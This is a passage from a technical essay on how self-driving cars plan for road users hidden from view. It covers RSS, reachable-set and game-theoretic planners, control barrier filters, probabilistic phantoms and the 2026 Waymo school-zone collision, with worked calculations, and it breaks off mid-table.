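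Under RSS, a car with many others around it works out the proper response to each of them separately. These responses can be combined because each response along the lane puts an upper limit on the car's acceleration, so obeying the strictest limit satisfies the rest. Without this structure, each pair among three situations could share a safe action even though no action was safe in all three. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the method would fail if a front car also had to speed up for someone approaching fast from behind.

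This changes the van scene at 12 metres, where braking hard would save a child and injure a motorcyclist. Under RSS, the rider is responsible for keeping a safe distance, and the car may brake as hard as b_max. A common safe action exists again, but only because "safe" now means that the car does not cause the collision, and the rider can still be seriously injured.

### The RSS rule for limited visibility

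One of the five common-sense rules behind RSS is to be careful where visibility is limited. In the formal version, a car must respond properly to everyone it can see and assume that any hidden spot may contain a road user moving at any possible speed, unless that would be an "unreasonable situation".

The exception is needed at a junction where a building blocks the view. A car far down the other road could always be going fast enough to cause a crash, so nobody could ever pull out without assuming a maximum speed for hidden cars. With that assumption, the car can creep forward until it sees far enough. On a motorway, the vehicle ahead might hide a stopped car. Guarding against that would mean staying about 45 metres back at 30 m/s, even with braking of 10 m/s². RSS instead lets the car assume that the driver ahead is also keeping a safe distance. If that driver swerves at the last moment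 and reveals a stopped car, the following car may hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such an accident may have no clearly responsible party.

One of the paper's own examples is a child hidden behind a parked car. The self-driving car is allowed to assume that the hidden pedestrian will not cut in. Read literally, this permits it to pass the parked car at 40 km/h. If the child runs out, the self-driving car must brake or swerve once she is visible, but it has done nothing wrong up to then.

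I would be too quick, though, to call that the model's fixed answer.

The limits on how hidden road users are assumed to behave can depend on the map, the priority rules and the street layout. The same paper gives pedestrians priority on a typical residential street and requires cars to be cautious there. If a developer assumes that a child could run out at 2 m/s, the car slows to a jogging pace beside the van. If the developer sets that speed to zero, the car doesn't slow at all, yet both designs can be said to follow RSS. The paper's pedestrian figures also need checking, because it gives a distance of roughly 15 metres for someone running at 10 km/h, while its stated delay of 0.5 seconds and its acceleration and braking of 2 m/s² yield about 5 metres.

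### Limits on what other people will do

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers what a safety model should assume about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. Developers can apply this phrase once they attach a quantity and a limit to it. For example, "the car ahead may brake suddenly" becomes a maximum deceleration, which is b_max in the RSS formula, and "someone may come out from behind the truck" becomes a maximum walking or running speed.

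Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, explains why the limits are less extreme than the worst that physics permits. If a car had to assume that every vehicle ahead could brake as hard as a race car, it would always keep the distance it needs behind a race car. In the RSS formula, with both cars at 30 m/s and the other values as before, raising b_max from 8 to 15 m/s² increases the gap from 42 to 68 metres, and other drivers would soon move into it.

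Somebody has to choose the numbers, because mathematics cannot determine how to balance preventing collisions against keeping the car useful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose them, with separate values for wet or icy roads. Weast stresses that a safe distance in Germany may differ from one in Italy.

When another road user exceeds an assumed limit, the proof no longer applies and a collision becomes possible. In the 40 km/h example, suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 m/s². If the rear car accelerates during its response time and then brakes at only 5 m/s², it needs about 1.5 metres more than it has to stop, and it hits the front car at 3.9 m/s (14 km/h). RSS still requires the rear car to avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another.

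A broken assumption can do little damage if the car was already slow. If the car passes the van at 3 m/s with one metre to spare, and the child runs at 3 m/s instead of the assumed 2 m/s, the car can hit her only if it is between 1.0 and 1.5 metres from her path when she appears. If a safety performance indicator shows people exceeding an assumed limit every week, the behaviour is foreseeable and the limit is wrong.

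### Staying safe after the sensors fail

The sight-distance rule assumes that the car keeps detecting what is in front of it. *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (Laine, Chiu and Tomlin, 2020) drops this assumption. It defines an "eyes-closed safety kernel" as the set of situations from which the car could still avoid a given obstacle even if it lost track of that obstacle at any moment.

A simple case needs only the formula for an oncoming cyclist. A car at 40 km/h last saw a pedestrian in its lane, and she can walk towards it at up to 2 m/s. With braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car stops in 14.6 metres and 2.4 seconds, during which she can cover 4.8 metres. If she was 20 metres away when the sensors failed, the car can stop blind before reaching her. At 18 metres it has no such guarantee. (This treats a stopped car as a safe one, a claim that gets its own examination later.)

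Laine and colleagues compute the set for more general motion in two stages:

1. *Work out where the obstacle could go.* Starting from its last known state, they calculate its reachable set, meaning all the states it could be in after each length of time, given limits on its speed and turning. They widen this region to allow for the size of both vehicles.
2. *Work backwards for the car.* They find every starting state from which some sequence of controls keeps the car out of the growing region at every moment up to a chosen time. Those states form the kernel.

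Formally, this is a game in which the car commits to its controls first, because it will see nothing that could make it change them. The obstacle, which is assumed to see the car throughout, then picks the response that is worst for the car. The outcome is the smallest safety margin at any time, and the kernel is the set of states from which the car can keep that margin at or above zero. Both stages use Hamilton-Jacobi equations, which are partial differential equations for computing the best achievable result from every state at once.

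The calculation happens in advance, and the car looks up its current value in a table within milliseconds. While it can see the obstacle, it can drive freely inside the kernel. When it detects that it has lost the obstacle, or nears the kernel's edge, it switches to the stored avoidance controls. For obstacles it has never seen, the first stage can start from every position beyond its sensors' range.

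Laine and colleagues demonstrated the method on a computer over 5 seconds with two simplified cars, one of them acting as the obstacle. The car had a top speed of 4 units and the obstacle a top speed of 3. The car could avoid the obstacle from every starting state except those where the two already overlapped or where it was heading at the obstacle and could not turn away in time. Some of the safe starting states were in places the obstacle could reach within the 5 seconds, because the car could leave before the obstacle arrived.

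The result would be worse on a real road. The car in the model sets its speed instantly, so it has no braking distance, and it escapes so often because it is faster than its pursuer. The method also assumes that the car notices the loss of its sensors at once, a hard problem that Laine and colleagues leave to others. A perception system that wrongly reports an empty lane with high confidence gives no signal to switch over. Computing time also grows exponentially with the number of quantities needed to describe the two vehicles, so it would rise steeply if the model included realistic braking and several pedestrians.

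### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless car operated by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), draws on video from the school and the car. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The road was dry. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone.

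Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, according to Blad (2026). In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, the company said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo presents the difference as evidence that its system improves safety.

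These three speeds allow a simple calculation, but not a reconstruction of the crash. The calculation assumes constant braking, with the same braking point and the same point of contact in each case. Braking over a fixed distance then reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here 17² − 6² = 253. A car that began braking at the same point from √253, or about 15.9 mph, would have stopped just as it reached her. From 15 mph, the limit in the zone the car had just left, it would have stopped with about a tenth of the braking distance to spare.

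Waymo's comparison with a human driver implies that its car reacted roughly a third of a second sooner than an attentive person would have, if both began at 17 mph and braked equally hard. At an assumed deceleration of 7 m/s², the Waymo braked for about 3.6 metres before contact, and the modelled human would have braked for about 1.3. A car travelling at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds. At 5 m/s², the delay would be about 0.4 seconds.

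A faster reaction does not show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed. A car at 17 mph that brakes at 7 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay must see a pedestrian at least 0.74 seconds before she reaches its path, according to the formula for someone stepping out from the side. The NTSB's account does not make clear whether the gaps in that queue gave the car that much time. A careful human might also have been driving more slowly beside a line of cars letting children out, and a comparison that starts the car and the human at the same speed leaves out that possibility.

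The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the drop-off hour and the presence of young pedestrians (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The investigation, opened on 28 January, also covers how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to speed limits and how it responded after the impact. In RSS terms, the question is whether a car outside a school at drop-off time may assume that no hidden child will run out. NHTSA mentions children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the vicinity, which would make that assumption difficult to defend.

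The NTSB's account was still preliminary in early September 2026 and did not include a probable cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a separate recall query in November into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations.

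## Planning for road users who may be hidden

Whether 17 mph was too fast beside the queue in Santa Monica depends on what the car should have assumed about the gaps between the vehicles. The stopping formulas determine whether a speed is too fast for one spot blocked from view and one kind of road user. A street has many such spots, and they shift as the car moves, so a planner has to repeat the calculation for all of them several times a second and then choose a speed.

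Worst-case planners assume that any region hidden from the sensors may contain a road user, who may move in any way within stated limits. They compute the reachable set, which is everywhere that road user could get to, and accept a plan only if the car can stay entirely out of it.

### Worst-case planning step by step

Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, work this out for hidden vehicles. Their simulated car has a map of the lanes and a sensor that sees 50 metres in every direction unless something is in the way. Ten times a second, the software goes through four steps:

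1. *Find the edges of the visible region.* The software traces the border of the area that the sensor can see and marks each place where the border cuts across a lane. It drops the places that cannot matter, such as those on a lane that never meets the car's route. Keeping one too many costs some computing time and does no other harm.
2. *Assume a vehicle at each remaining edge.* This vehicle can be anywhere along the edge, can point up to 22.5 degrees to either side of the lane's direction, and can have any speed from zero to 10 per cent above the limit.
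3. *Grow the reachable sets forward.* For each short interval over the next couple of seconds, the software works out all the ground that the vehicle could occupy. One calculation limits only its acceleration, to 10 m/s² in any direction. Another keeps it in its lane and below its top speed. The reachable set is the ground that both calculations allow.
4. *Test the plan together with a fallback.* A candidate plan consists of a tenth of a second of the drive that the car wants, followed by a fallback manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. The software accepts the candidate if the car would stay clear of every reachable set until it is in a safe state. Otherwise it moves the intended acceleration closer to that of the fallback and tries again.

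If no candidate passes, the car carries out the fallback it verified in the previous cycle. Each accepted plan comes with a new verified fallback, so a car that starts with a safe fallback always has one. The proof works only if the sets contain everything the hidden vehicle could do, so Orzechowski and colleagues use a larger shape that encloses the exact one wherever the exact outline would be hard to compute.

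The sets leave out some real road users. The software ignores hidden vehicles in lanes without right of way, so the sets exclude a driver who speeds past a give-way sign. They also exclude a driver going 30 per cent over the limit. Orzechowski and colleagues defend such gaps by appealing to who would be to blame for a crash, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does. The child beyond the van is missing too, because the assumed road users all start in traffic lanes. To include her, developers would have to treat the ground between parked vehicles as another edge and use a running speed there instead of the speed limit.

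Gentler fallback braking makes the software reject more plans, because the car takes longer to stop and the reachable sets of hidden road users grow larger. Stopping from 9 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 2.25 seconds, during which a hidden car at 15.4 m/s could travel about 35 metres. At a more comfortable 2 m/s², stopping takes 4.5 seconds, and the hidden car could travel about 69 metres.

Orzechowski and colleagues simulated three junctions based on real ones in Germany. At a T-junction, a large container hid traffic from the east until the car was about 2 metres from merging. The main road's speed limit was 14 m/s. A planner that ignored hidden vehicles kept the car at 9 m/s for 2.1 seconds, then detected another vehicle and braked as hard as it could, but too late to prevent a collision unless the other driver reacted. With the four steps, the car slowed early and stopped to give way. If no vehicle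 had been coming, it could have merged after slowing to about 2.4 m/s.

### Remembering what was clear

In another simulation, a passing vehicle blocked the car's view of a lane it had partly seen a moment before. The planner had no memory, so it treated the lane as if the car had never seen it and slowed the car more than necessary. Orzechowski and colleagues left the remedy, tracking hidden areas over time, to future work.

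Memory of earlier views can let a self-driving car go when it would otherwise have to wait. Suppose a car at a junction sees that the first 60 metres of a side road are clear, and then a truck pulls up and blocks the view. A planner without memory has to assume that a vehicle is just behind the truck, perhaps 10 metres from the junction and moving at the 15 m/s speed limit, so it could arrive in 0.7 seconds. A planner with memory can use the last clear view, when the nearest vehicle was at least 60 metres away. Two seconds after that view, the vehicle can have covered at most 30 metres, so it is still at least 30 metres from the junction and needs at least two more seconds to get there. If the car can clear the junction in 1.5 seconds, it can go.

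An earlier observation of the side road stops helping the planner after four seconds without a new one, because a vehicle could have reached the junction by then. The result also depends on the assumed speed limit. If drivers may exceed it by 10 per cent, the nearest vehicle could be 27 metres away after two seconds. If there is a driveway 20 metres up the side road, the planner has to treat it as a separate place where a vehicle could be hidden.

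The general rule can be written as

H′ = Reach(H ∪ S) \ V.

H is the set of states that hidden road users could have now, and S is the set of states of those in view. Reach gives every state that any of them could have at the next time step. V is the set of states that the car could then see, and the backslash means that the planner removes these. The update includes S because a vehicle in view can drive behind the truck. It is the same update that the earlier algorithm applies to information sets, with the observation that nobody new has appeared.

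The car can also use memory to limit how fast it must assume a hidden vehicle is going. Suppose 8 metres of road are hidden, and the car has watched both ends for four seconds and seen nothing enter. Any vehicle still inside has been moving slowly or standing still. If it can accelerate at up to 4 m/s², it comes out at no more than 8 m/s, even where the speed limit is 15 m/s. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) uses this kind of bound, based on the length of the hidden stretch and what the car has observed so far.

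### Slowing down before the view shrinks

A planner can always keep a safe fallback and still give its passengers an unpleasant ride. Orzechowski and colleagues noticed that their car switched to its fallback in every scenario, even with no other traffic, and suggested that a better planner would slow down earlier. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) presents one that accounts for what the car will be able to see a few seconds ahead.

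Nyberg and colleagues' July 2026 paper cites three collisions that Waymo reported to the US regulator. In October 2023, a Waymo car collided with a passenger car that had been behind a city bus at a San Francisco intersection. In February 2024, at another intersection in the city, a Waymo struck a cyclist who had been behind a delivery truck. In April 2024, in Phoenix, an SUV waiting in the next lane blocked the view of a vehicle turning left across the Waymo's path. According to the paper, the collisions caused only minor injuries and the reports assign no blame.

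The planner builds a plan out of short segments, and each segment has to meet two conditions. In the *hope* scenario, everyone in view moves as predicted and nobody comes out of hiding. The car must not hit anyone in this scenario:

car(tₙ, tₙ₊₁) ∩ seen(tₙ, tₙ₊₁) = ∅.

Here car(tₙ, tₙ₊₁) is the space the car occupies at each moment of the segment, and seen(tₙ, tₙ₊₁) is the same for the road users in view. The symbol ∅ means the empty set, so the two never overlap.

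The *prepare* condition concerns what happens after the segment. From its end, the car must have a fallback that avoids everyone, seen or hidden, whatever they do within the model's limits:

fallback(tₙ₊₁, tₛ) ∩ reach(tₙ₊₁, tₛ) = ∅,

where tₛ is the time at which the fallback brings the car to a safe state. (The paper prints both conditions with ≠ in place of =. Its pseudocode has them the right way round, since it discards a segment when either overlap is not empty.)

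For later segments, the planner works out what the hidden set will be if nobody has appeared by then. This set excludes road that the car will have seen to be clear, so the planner can include higher speeds for when the view opens up. If somebody does appear, the car still has its fallback. The first segment must pass a stricter test because the car starts driving it immediately. Both the segment and its fallback must be safe whatever anyone could do from the present moment on.

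The planner replans every 0.2 seconds by growing a tree of trajectories. From the car's current state, it generates 128 candidate segments that lead towards various speeds. It sorts them into 32 bins by speed, keeps the valid segment with the lowest penalty in each bin, and extends each of these with another 128 candidates. After five levels, covering five seconds, it picks the complete plan with the lowest penalty. The penalty adds up the squared jerk (the rate at which the acceleration changes) and the squared difference between the car's speed and its target speed. The bins limit the search to about 16,500 segments at most, whereas five levels without them could produce 34 billion plans. If no valid plan remains, the car uses the fallback from the previous cycle.

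Nyberg and colleagues tested this on a simulated road with a crest. The car starts 50 metres before the crest at 14 m/s, with a target speed of 15 m/s and maximum braking of 5 m/s². At first it can see 50 metres of road, up to the top. This distance shrinks as the car approaches, to 15 metres after it has driven 35 metres. The planner has the shape of the road, so it can calculate in advance how far the car will see. The road beyond the crest is clear in one run and has a stationary vehicle on it in the other.

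With 15 metres in view and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the stopping formula gives a limit of 11.3 m/s. A planner that checked only the hope condition kept close to 15 m/s and could not stop when the vehicle came into view. (According to the formula, a car at 15 m/s that first sees the vehicle from 15 metres would hit it at about 10 m/s.)

Nyberg and colleagues then gave the same planner a safety filter that checked each plan against possible hidden vehicles. The filter changed nothing for two seconds, then triggered emergency braking whether or not there was anything beyond the crest. The car stopped just in time to avoid the stationary vehicle. When the road was clear, the car accelerated sharply after braking until the filter restrained it again.

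The full planner, which checks both conditions at every level of the tree, slowed the car in advance. The filter never had to intervene, and the car stopped for the stationary vehicle. Slowing evenly from 14 to 11.3 m/s over the first 35 metres requires a deceleration of about 1 m/s², a fifth of the car's full braking.

The test has little in common with the collisions that motivated it. Those collisions involved crossing or turning traffic at intersections, whereas the simulated car drives along a single lane and controls only its speed. The simulation does show that when a filter is added to a planner that ignores hidden traffic, the car can avoid the crash and still drive badly.

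Nyberg and colleagues also assume that the self-driving car detects everything in its line of sight. This matters more for a planner with memory, because if the perception software misses a dark car 50 metres away, the planner deletes that car from the hidden set. The planner may then treat the road as clear for several seconds while the dark car is out of sight. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating a margin of the visible region as hidden, which would help as long as the margin covers every region where the sensors might miss something.

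### Moving the car to see more

Slowing down gives a car more time to look, but changing position can reveal far more road. For example, a car may be stuck on a two-lane road behind a truck 2.5 metres wide, with the lane centres 3.5 metres apart and the car's sensor in the middle of its lane. From 10 metres behind the truck, the sensor can see 28 metres up the middle of the oncoming lane. Dropping back to 30 metres extends the view to 84 metres, while staying at 10 metres and moving one metre towards the centre line extends it to 100 metres. If the car is travelling at 12 m/s and an oncoming vehicle at 20 m/s, that sideways move increases the warning time from 0.9 to 3.1 seconds.

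Active perception means choosing movements in order to see more. Zhang and Fisac derive it from a game in which a hidden driver tries to hit the car. In the first stage, the car has to commit to a path without seeing the driver, as in Laine and colleagues' game. In the second stage, the driver has come into view, both can see each other, and the car can respond to each move.

Two sets determine who wins. The *danger zone* contains the states of the other vehicle from which the car could no longer escape, even with a perfect view. The *forward hidden set* contains the states that the other vehicle could have reached without coming into view. Zhang and Fisac prove that the car can guarantee its safety exactly when it has a path that avoids the known obstacles and satisfies

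hidden(t) ∩ danger(t) = ∅ at every time t.

So the other driver may come close, as long as the self-driving car would detect this in time to get away. This is easier than finding one path that avoids the entire reachable set. In two seconds, an oncoming car will either have appeared or not, and the planner can prepare a different response for each case.

In the truck scenario, a planner that used this rule first slowed down to open a gap and then moved into the oncoming lane. It held a steady speed beside the truck while it checked the road ahead of it, so that it could still drop back. Nobody had programmed it to peek round the truck. It was looking for the plan that made the most progress over 7.5 seconds, and a better view made more plans permissible. When the simulation sent an oncoming vehicle early, the car returned to its place behind the truck. (Stopping would not have been a fallback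 here, because Zhang and Fisac don't count a car standing in the oncoming lane as safe.)

The proof covers one hidden opponent. The planner can include others, but it has to avoid their whole reachable sets, which makes it more cautious again. Solving the game exactly can also take too long for real-time driving, so the prototype uses a simplified car model for which a short list of manoeuvres is enough.

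### Contingency planning and OcclusionCBF

Contingency planning means preparing a main plan and a backup that begin the same way. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that computes an "exploration" trajectory, which maintains speed, and a more cautious fallback. The two are identical for the first half-second, so the car can delay choosing between them.

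Each trajectory has its own speed cap, which depends on a risk score. To get the score, the software spreads imaginary vehicles evenly over the hidden stretch of a lane, gives them speeds between 0 and 10 m/s and estimates where they could be within four seconds. A higher score lowers the cap, down to a fixed minimum. This method is weaker than a worst-case guarantee because the score increases with the length of the hidden stretch, so a short stretch scores low even though one vehicle in it could do just as much damage. Zheng and colleagues also assume that hidden vehicles stay in their lanes, and they say their method does not yet handle pedestrians well.

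Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, leave the planner alone and correct its commands. The name refers to control barrier functions. Such a function h is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary of safety. The filter allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative.

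The filter draws a polygon around each blocked region and moves its sides outwards at the top speed of anything that might be hidden inside. It then simulates a backup manoeuvre, which must stay outside the growing polygons and end in a state from which the robot can remain safe. Of the commands that keep this backup available, the filter chooses the one closest to the planner's command. Because the polygons grow in all directions, they can account for a pedestrian who ignores the lanes.

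| Method | Guarantee | Computation | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Fisac | No collision with one hidden opponent, or with others if the car avoids their whole reachable sets | Often too slow if solved exactly, fast for a simplified car | In simulation, crossed a T-junction and overtook a truck |
| Zheng and colleagues | Speed caps from a risk score, with no proof against every hidden vehicle | 23.8 milliseconds per plan on average | No collision at one simulated intersection, and a successful run with a robot at one-tenth scale |
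| Kim and colleagues | No collision with anything in the predicted regions, if a backup still exists after each new observation | 1.6 to 4.5 milliseconds per update | In the most crowded simulations, 86 per cent success for a robot with limited turning and 70 per cent for one with limited braking |

The unsuccessful OcclusionCBF trials ended either in a collision or with the filter unable to find a permissible command, despite a proof that the robot avoids every hidden obstacle it has allowed for. The proof depends on the robot still having a valid backup after each new observation. In a crowd, obstacles keep creating new blind spots, and sometimes no backup is left. The proof also requires the filter to check every moment of the backup manoeuvre, but the software checks only a sample. None of the five other methods that Kim and colleagues tested did better under the same conditions.

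The planner by Zheng and colleagues, one of those methods, took 77 to 89 milliseconds per update in this comparison, three to four times as long as in its own paper. The programming language, computer and test scenes differed, so the table gives only a rough idea of which method is faster. The robots in Kim and colleagues' simulations also had a top speed of 1 m/s, a slow walk. A car at 15 m/s needs a much longer backup manoeuvre, so the polygons would have more time to grow.

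All three methods worked with better information than a car on the road would have. In simulation, Zhang and Fisac's car and Kim and colleagues' robots received the exact states of visible vehicles. In the one-tenth-scale experiment, an external camera system located the vehicles to within millimetres.

### The cost in travel time

Worst-case planning has a reputation for making cars too slow to be useful. The clearest evidence is Zhang and Fisac's comparison of their method with a planner that avoids the whole reachable set of every hidden vehicle. That planner always stopped at the T-junction and never went on, and it stayed behind the truck on the two-lane road. The reachable set grows the further ahead the planner looks, and this planner did not account for what the car would see on the way.

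Freezing is not inevitable, though, because the car in Orzechowski and colleagues' simulation could pass its T-junction at 2.4 m/s. They give no travel times, but the delay can be estimated. Braking from 9 to 2.4 m/s at 4 m/s² and speeding up again at 2 m/s² takes about 5 seconds and covers 28 metres. At a constant 9 m/s, the same distance takes 3.1 seconds. Slowing down therefore adds a little under 2 seconds, and a driver turning at that corner would have to slow down anyway. On a road like the one in Nyberg and colleagues' test, driving at 11.3 instead of 15 m/s adds 2.2 seconds for every 100 metres where the view is short.

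Only Zheng and colleagues report travel times. With their planner, a simulated car crossed a busy intersection in 12.5 seconds. With two other planners, it took 16.4 and 17.9 seconds and almost or completely stopped. They attribute the longer times to excessive caution in the other planners. With a version of their planner that ignored hidden vehicles, the car crashed.

These times don't settle the objection, because none of the three planners guarantees safety against every hidden vehicle, as Orzechowski and colleagues' method does. One of the slower planners prepares for a short list of possible situations, and the other is a general-purpose trajectory optimizer. But planners with the same task differed by more than 5 seconds at one intersection without colliding, so part of the slowness comes from the design of the planner. Roughly 4 seconds of delay remained even for the fastest car,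 which would have covered its route of about 58 metres in a little over 8 seconds at its target speed of 7 m/s. Some of that delay came from traffic that it could see.

The objection is strongest on a street lined with parked cars, which none of these planners had to drive along. The earlier limit of 3 m/s applies when the car passes one metre from the parked cars. If children could step out anywhere along the row, driving 200 metres would take 67 seconds, compared with 18 seconds at 40 km/h. Better planning cannot recover much of that time, because the view into each gap opens only as the car reaches it. Keeping two metres from the parked cars would reduce the time to 25 seconds. On a narrow street, a developer who finds 67 seconds unacceptable has to make a less cautious assumption about hidden children, and then needs to know how often real children will break it.

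## Using probabilities for hidden objects and detection errors

A developer needs probabilities to estimate how often somebody is standing in a gap between parked vans. The car's sensors can improve these probabilities only for ground within their view.

### Updating a belief when the sensors detect nobody

Suppose that 2 per cent of the spots a car checks have a pedestrian in them. In clear view, the car's detector misses 10 per cent of pedestrians, and it never reports one who is not there. (These numbers are invented.) The detector now reports nobody at a spot in clear view. The probability that a pedestrian is there and the detector missed her is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, and the probability that the spot is empty is 0.98. Bayes' rule gives

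0.002 ÷ (0.002 + 0.98) ≈ 0.002,

so the probability of a pedestrian has dropped from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

If a van hides the spot, the detector misses everybody there. The calculation becomes 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98), and the probability stays at 2 per cent. A missing detection is evidence of an empty spot only where the sensor would have picked somebody up. Software that applied the 10 per cent miss rate to all ground, visible or not, would rate the space beyond the van as ten times safer than it is. (Clear readings lowered the probability in the earlier van example only because the car could see the lane.)

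Partial views give values in between. If the van hides half of the places where a pedestrian could be standing, the overall miss rate is 55 per cent, and the probability that a pedestrian is there after a reading with no detection is 1.1 per cent.

Repeated readings are easy to overrate because a detector that overlooks a dark coat in one camera frame will probably overlook it in the next. If misses were independent, the probability that a pedestrian is present would fall to about two in a trillion after ten empty readings in clear view. But if half of the misses come from pedestrians whom the detector never finds, the probability levels off at about one in a thousand, however many readings the car takes.

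### Weighing expected harm against delay

A planner based on a POMDP, the model of decisions under partial observability introduced earlier, uses such a belief to score its actions. For a belief b and an action a, the score is

Q(b, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over the states in the belief and everything that could follow from them. A collision brings a large negative reward, and a delay a small one.

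Zhang (2024), in *Efficient and Anticipatory Behavior Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, gives the penalties one such planner uses. Hitting a detected road user adds 100,000 points, and each step adds 200 points for every 1 m/s below the target speed. Suppose the car would hit a pedestrian unless it drove 5 m/s below the target speed for one step. Slowing down would add 1,000 points, leaving out the penalty for braking. If the probability that the pedestrian is there is 2 per cent, holding speed has an expected penalty of 2,000 points, so the car slows down. At 0.2 per cent, the expected penalty is about 200 points, so the car holds its speed.

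For hidden road users, the planner places phantoms, which are imaginary vehicles and pedestrians, at the edges of the visible area. The penalty for hitting a phantom is only 10,000 points, but phantoms appear often. At a pedestrian crossing, a phantom has up to a 20 per cent chance of appearing at each step. Each metre of hidden walking path that comes into view adds another 20 percentage points. The expected harm depends on the product of probability and penalty, so a tenfold overestimate of the probability cancels a tenfold reduction in the penalty. Zhang found the penalties by trial and error in simulation. They produce reasonable driving, but they don't represent the price of an injury or a measured accident rate.

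In simulation, Zhang compared this planner with a version in which a phantom always appears and moves at the highest permitted speed. At a crossing partly hidden by a parked car, that version approached but never drove on. It also got stuck at a bus stop. The planner with appearance probabilities crept forward, stopped when two pedestrians came out, and drove on after they had crossed.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe worst-case methods in general as a special case of probabilistic ones, with every phantom vehicle given a probability of 100 per cent. That fits the version that got stuck, but it leaves out how the planners treat a collision they predict with certainty. A planner with finite penalties may still accept the collision if avoiding it incurs large enough penalties elsewhere, while a worst-case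 planner rejects the plan.

Zhang also ran 500 simulated left turns at an intersection where a large building hid an approaching vehicle, which would not brake for the car. With its own sensors only, the car had 6 collisions and ran out of time in 10 runs. Its average speed was 5.05 m/s, compared with 6.26 m/s for a planner that knew where everybody was. A version that also received messages from another vehicle with a view of the hidden lane had no collisions and averaged 5.73 m/s. (Even no collisions in 500 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 0.6 per cent.)

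### States that drop out of the belief

One of Zhang's test scenes shows what happens when the model excludes a possible event. A truck hid a cyclist who was about to come out of a lower-priority road without yielding. The planner gave zero probability to anyone coming out of that road, so it drove into the intersection beside the truck at full speed and hit the cyclist.

A careless update can also reduce a probability to zero. Zhang uses roadside traffic mirrors to adjust a phantom's appearance probability. If the mirror detector outputs a confidence p that something is coming, Zhang adds tanh(5(p − 0.5)), which ranges from nearly −1 to nearly +1. At p = 0.4 this correction is −0.46, so a 20 per cent appearance probability drops to zero, despite the detector's 40 per cent confidence that something is coming. Bayes' rule would keep the probability above zero if the detector sometimes misses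 people.

A planner that works with a sample of states, like the one by Sheng and colleagues, can also miss a dangerous state that is in the belief. A state with a probability of 0.002, like the pedestrian whom the detector missed, is absent from 500 independent samples with probability

0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

In 37 per cent of its planning cycles, such a planner would find no expected harm. In another 26 per cent, it would draw the state at least twice and overestimate the harm. Reducing the chance of missing the state to 1 per cent takes about 2,300 samples. Alternatively, the planner can draw dangerous states more often than their probability implies and give each one less weight, which keeps the average correct. Zhang's use of frequent phantoms with a reduced penalty has a similar effect.

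### A limit on the probability of collision

The score in a POMDP planner adds harm and delay together, so it puts no limit on the harm. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, set such a limit directly. Let Ψ be the probability, given what the car can observe, that it will keep a minimum distance from every pedestrian over the next T seconds. The designer chooses a tolerance ε, and the car may use only those accelerations for which

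dΨ/dt ≥ −η(Ψ − (1 − ε)),

where η is a number between 0 and 1. The condition has the same form as the control barrier function in OcclusionCBF, with a probability in place of a distance. If Ψ is already below 1 − ε, it must rise.

For a car at position p with speed v and acceleration u, the left side is (∂Ψ/∂v)u + (∂Ψ/∂p)v. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and Ψ is 0.92, with a limit of 0.90 and η = 0.2. Each further metre lowers Ψ by 0.01, and each extra metre per second lowers it by 0.05. The condition becomes −0.05u − 0.1 ≥ −0.004, so the car must brake at 1.92 m/s² or harder. The condition is linear in u, so a computer can quickly find the permitted acceleration closest to the planner's choice.

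Wang and colleagues prove that if a car starts with Ψ at or above 1 − ε and meets the condition at every step, its probability of safety stays at or above 1 − ε. The theorem assumes that a permitted acceleration always exists and that the car has the correct value of Ψ. In the experiments, that value came from a precomputed table. For each starting position and speed, Wang and colleagues simulated many approaches to a crossing with pedestrians arriving at random, and calculated the share without a collision.

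The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, with a parked truck hiding pedestrians who walked out at 1 m/s. The table gives the share of 50 runs without a collision and the travel time for the new method and three more cautious ones. The limit was 90 per cent in the first and third rows and 95 per cent in the second.

| Start | Probability limit | Brake at any risk | Stop, then go | Reachable sets |
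|---|---|---|---|---|
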